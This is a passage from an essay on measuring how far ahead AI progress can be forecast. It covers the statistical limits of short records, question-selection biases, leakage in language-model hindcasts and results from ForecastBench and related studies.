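Under the table's assumption, a forecaster without skill beats the baseline half the time. Researchers usually want the chance of a lucky result to be below 5%, so even a forecaster with a perfect record would need five wins. Nobody could reach that number, and so establish skill at forecasting five years ahead, until 2037. Starting a new five-year window every year gives more windows, but neighboring ones share four of their five years, so their results aren't independent.

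Even skill at one-year forecasts is hard to establish. Suppose a skilled forecaster beats the baseline in 70% of years. Ruling out luck takes at least 11 wins in 14 years, and this forecaster would manage that only about 36% of the time. The rest of the time, the stepwise test would stop at once and give a horizon of zero. A test that used the size of the errors would do better than one that only counts wins, but it would still often stop too early.

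The windows also aren't independent, because one trend can produce many of the wins. If the results of any two windows have a correlation of r, then n windows carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r at 0.3, the 14 one-year windows are worth about three.

A long unbroken trend is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a trend has lasted 14 years, the yearly chance of a break could still be as high as 19%, because a trend with that risk would last 14 years about one time in twenty. The chance of a break within the next five years would then be 66%. An estimated horizon for AI should therefore be given as a wide range, such as "at least one year, and possibly more than ten".

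### Biases in the questions

People write forecasting questions about things that seem uncertain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that forecasting sites favor topics that competitive forecasters find interesting. If forecasters would average a Brier score of 0.01 on eight of ten AI questions and 0.24 on the other two, their average across all ten would be 0.056. In a tournament that included only the last two because they were more interesting, the average would be 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Drawing questions at random from a fixed list avoids this selection bias.

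Forecasts of when an event will happen cause a different problem, because they can be graded early only if the event happens early. Imagine 100 milestones, each with a 10% chance of being reached in any year. A well-calibrated forecaster gives each a 41% chance of being reached within five years. After two years, AI has reached about 19 of them. Anyone who grades only those 19 will see that they all happened, although the forecaster gave each a 41% chance, and will wrongly conclude that the forecaster badly underestimated AI. After five years, AI will have reached about 41 of the 100, as forecast. The organizers should therefore wait for the deadline before grading any questions.

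The same effect can reveal answers in a hindcast. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that somebody is grading the answer in 2025 can deduce that it is "no". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had settled early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for similar reasons.

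Dropping tests once models have solved them favors forecasters who expect slow progress. In the last section's example, AI reached 512 times today's level after three years in the fast case and 35 times in the slow one. Suppose a test can't measure anything above 50 times today's level. If the organizers cancel questions about a dropped test, forecasts are scored only in the slow case, so people who always predict slow progress will have an excellent record.

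Rare events distort records too. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Until it happens, someone who correctly says 2% will score slightly worse than someone who says 0%, and there is a 75% chance that the catastrophe won't happen in 14 years.

### Pooling many AI series

Farmer and Lafond compensated for short records by pooling data on 53 technologies, including some as unrelated as milk and transistors. Researchers could do the same with measures of AI, but pooling would probably help less because most of these measures depend on the same chips, investors and research methods, so a single shock could affect many of them at once.

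By the formula above, if errors in any two series have a correlation of 0.5, 20 series are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of series is worth more than two. If the correlation is 0.1, 20 series are worth about seven. Adding a tenth programming test is therefore much less useful than adding a series on driverless taxi trips, household robots or electricity demand. However, such different quantities may have different horizons, which a pooled estimate would hide.

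### Hindcasts by language models

If a language model could forecast from a past date without using what it has learned about later events, it could produce thousands of hindcasts in a day, at any lead time. Telling it to ignore later events may not be enough. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) proposes checking economic forecasts by changing the date on which the model is supposedly forecasting, while keeping the description of the economy and the information cutoff the same. If the forecasts change, the model is using information from its training about the date.

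Web searches limited to older pages can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the city's virology institute appeared prominently in the results, though it became widely known only during the pandemic.

Leaks would be especially damaging to an estimate of a horizon. Suppose researchers ask a model trained on text up to the end of 2025 to make forecasts as if it were January 2024. The model may have learned the outcomes for 2024 and 2025 from that text, but not those for 2026. Its accuracy would fall for forecasts more than two years ahead, and the researchers could mistake the end of its training data for a predictability horizon.

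Even a weak memory of the outcome makes a model's forecasts look much more accurate. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, which reduces the squared error by a fraction w(2 − w). Suppose that, without the leak, a model would have given a 40% chance to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, cuts the score by three quarters, to 0.09.

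The usual check for whether a model has already seen the outcomes it is asked to predict, known as a leak, is to compare its scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only events that came after their training data ended. Four of the five did better on the earlier events, which would normally suggest a leak, but they couldn't have memorized any of the outcomes. They did better because models know more about the world close to the end of their training data. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish this legitimate advantage from a leak. They propose either looking for a sudden jump in error exactly where the training data end or comparing the model with a similar one that hasn't seen the outcomes.

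Other researchers train models only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, each trained on text up to a different year. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model trained on English text from before 1931. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most of all for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. The plateau resembles a horizon of a few decades, but surprise also depends on unfamiliar words, and there was no baseline. The training data also included some later text, since the model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

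In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) instead had nine models forecast 216 resolved betting markets using only Reddit posts written before a chosen date. They also tested two of the models with that cutoff at four points in each market's life, and accuracy hardly changed. This is weak evidence about long lead times, because the median forecast date was only 23 days before the market closed. They also kept only markets for which Reddit contained strong evidence beforehand, judged partly by whether that evidence supported the actual outcome. This selection probably makes the events look more predictable than they were.

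Simulated worlds avoid leaks altogether. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had 28 models forecast quantities such as population and treasury in a computer strategy game. At the shortest lead time, more capable models gave more accurate ranges, with a correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. At the longest, they did worse, with a correlation of −0.42. The capable models recognized fast growth but projected it too far ahead, so their upper estimates were much too high when a war or conquest ended it. The same happened with real data on measles, house prices and hyperinflation. In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, one model's response noted that a currency reform might end the inflation, but its central estimate was still about seven million times too high.

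On yes-or-no questions about the game, the more capable models still did better, with a correlation of 0.45. But such questions can hide huge errors. Suppose two forecasters both give a 30% chance that a quantity will exceed 50, but one puts the top of the likely range at 100 and the other at 10,000. If the outcome is 30, both get the same Brier score. Many AI quantities grow exponentially, and those trends could break in the same way, so a study of AI's horizon should score the whole range of values a forecaster considers likely.

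But even perfect hindcasts wouldn't lengthen the record. A million forecasts about AI since 2012 would all be graded against the same 14 years.

### Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Researchers could also score a long-range forecast against a later forecast of the same event. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun proposes a chain in which an AI model predicts what it will predict at the next step, and only the last prediction is scored against the outcome. A consistent bias can build up along the chain. If each of ten yearly predictions leans 2 percentage points too high, the first could be 20 points too high. Training on the error at each step should reduce this bias, but the chain still needs a real outcome at the end.

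*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) scores traders against a reference forecast instead of an outcome. There is some evidence that this can motivate people to be accurate. In an experiment in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), people who had to predict other forecasters' answers were as accurate as people scored against real events, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

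Later forecasts can also show how much people learn as an event approaches. Suppose a forecaster gives an event in 2036 a 50% chance, and evidence over the next five years moves this to either 30% or 70%. If the forecaster is well calibrated throughout, the expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.21. This drop of 0.04 is the square of the 0.20 change in probability. Researchers could use the average squared revision to estimate how much skill forecasters gain between two lead times, without waiting for 2036.

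This method works only if the forecasters are well calibrated. Forecasters who overreact to news can revise their forecasts a lot without learning anything. Agreement with later forecasts also doesn't rule out a shared mistake. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, so scoring either group against the other would have partly rewarded that error.

### What current projects record

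The project closest to the study described here is the Forecasting Research Institute's *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which compares AI systems with human forecasters. Some of its questions come from betting markets and forecasting sites, and the rest from regularly updated data. Forecasters answer each data question for eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead. The human forecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so the three-year results will start to arrive in July 2027, the five-year results in July 2029 and the ten-year results in 2034.

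For now, the data questions can show accuracy only up to one year ahead. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that most resolved questions have the shortest lead times. The data questions also cover subjects such as armed conflict, interest rates and share prices rather than AI progress, though the same format would suit AI.

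In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The superforecasters had answered different questions two years earlier, so the comparison relies on adjusting for question difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, along with questions that ask for ranges.

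Measured skill also depends on the baseline. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices they had been given. The entries have skill against a 50% guess, but as of August 11 none had been shown to beat those prices once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Some models had copied the price. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions.

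Other contests cover shorter periods. In its spring 2026 contest, Metaculus scored 173 forecasting bots on 297 questions about events between January and May, so the results can't show how accurate forecasts are more than a year ahead.

### What to look for by 2030

The next batch of questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. They cover the date of the first advanced AI, American spending on computer research, and labor force participation in rich countries. By then, ForecastBench will also have five-year results.

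A short horizon would be more likely if forecasts beat a continued trend at one year but not at three, five or eight, and if this held for quantities with different causes. With a short horizon, some forecasts should also be too high and others too low, and far more than a fifth of outcomes should fall outside the forecasters' 80% ranges. People who were accurate about 2025 would do no better than others on the questions for 2030.

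Forecasts that were still more accurate than trend extrapolation at five and eight years would be evidence for a long horizon, especially where the trend changed pace. About 80% of outcomes should also fall within the 80% ranges, and the people who were most accurate early on should still be more accurate than the others.

Two other results would be easy to misread. If nearly all the forecasts are too low, the cause may be a correctable bias, and forecasts may fail to beat the trend baseline only because the trends continued.

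All these forecasts end at around the same time, so one surprise in 2029 could make most of them wrong. Suppose the results favoring a long horizon have a 60% chance of appearing if the horizon really is long, and a 30% chance if it is short. Someone who thought a long horizon was 50% likely should raise that to 67% after seeing them. A second, independent success with five-year forecasts made in 2030 would raise it to 80%, but those results wouldn't be available until 2035.
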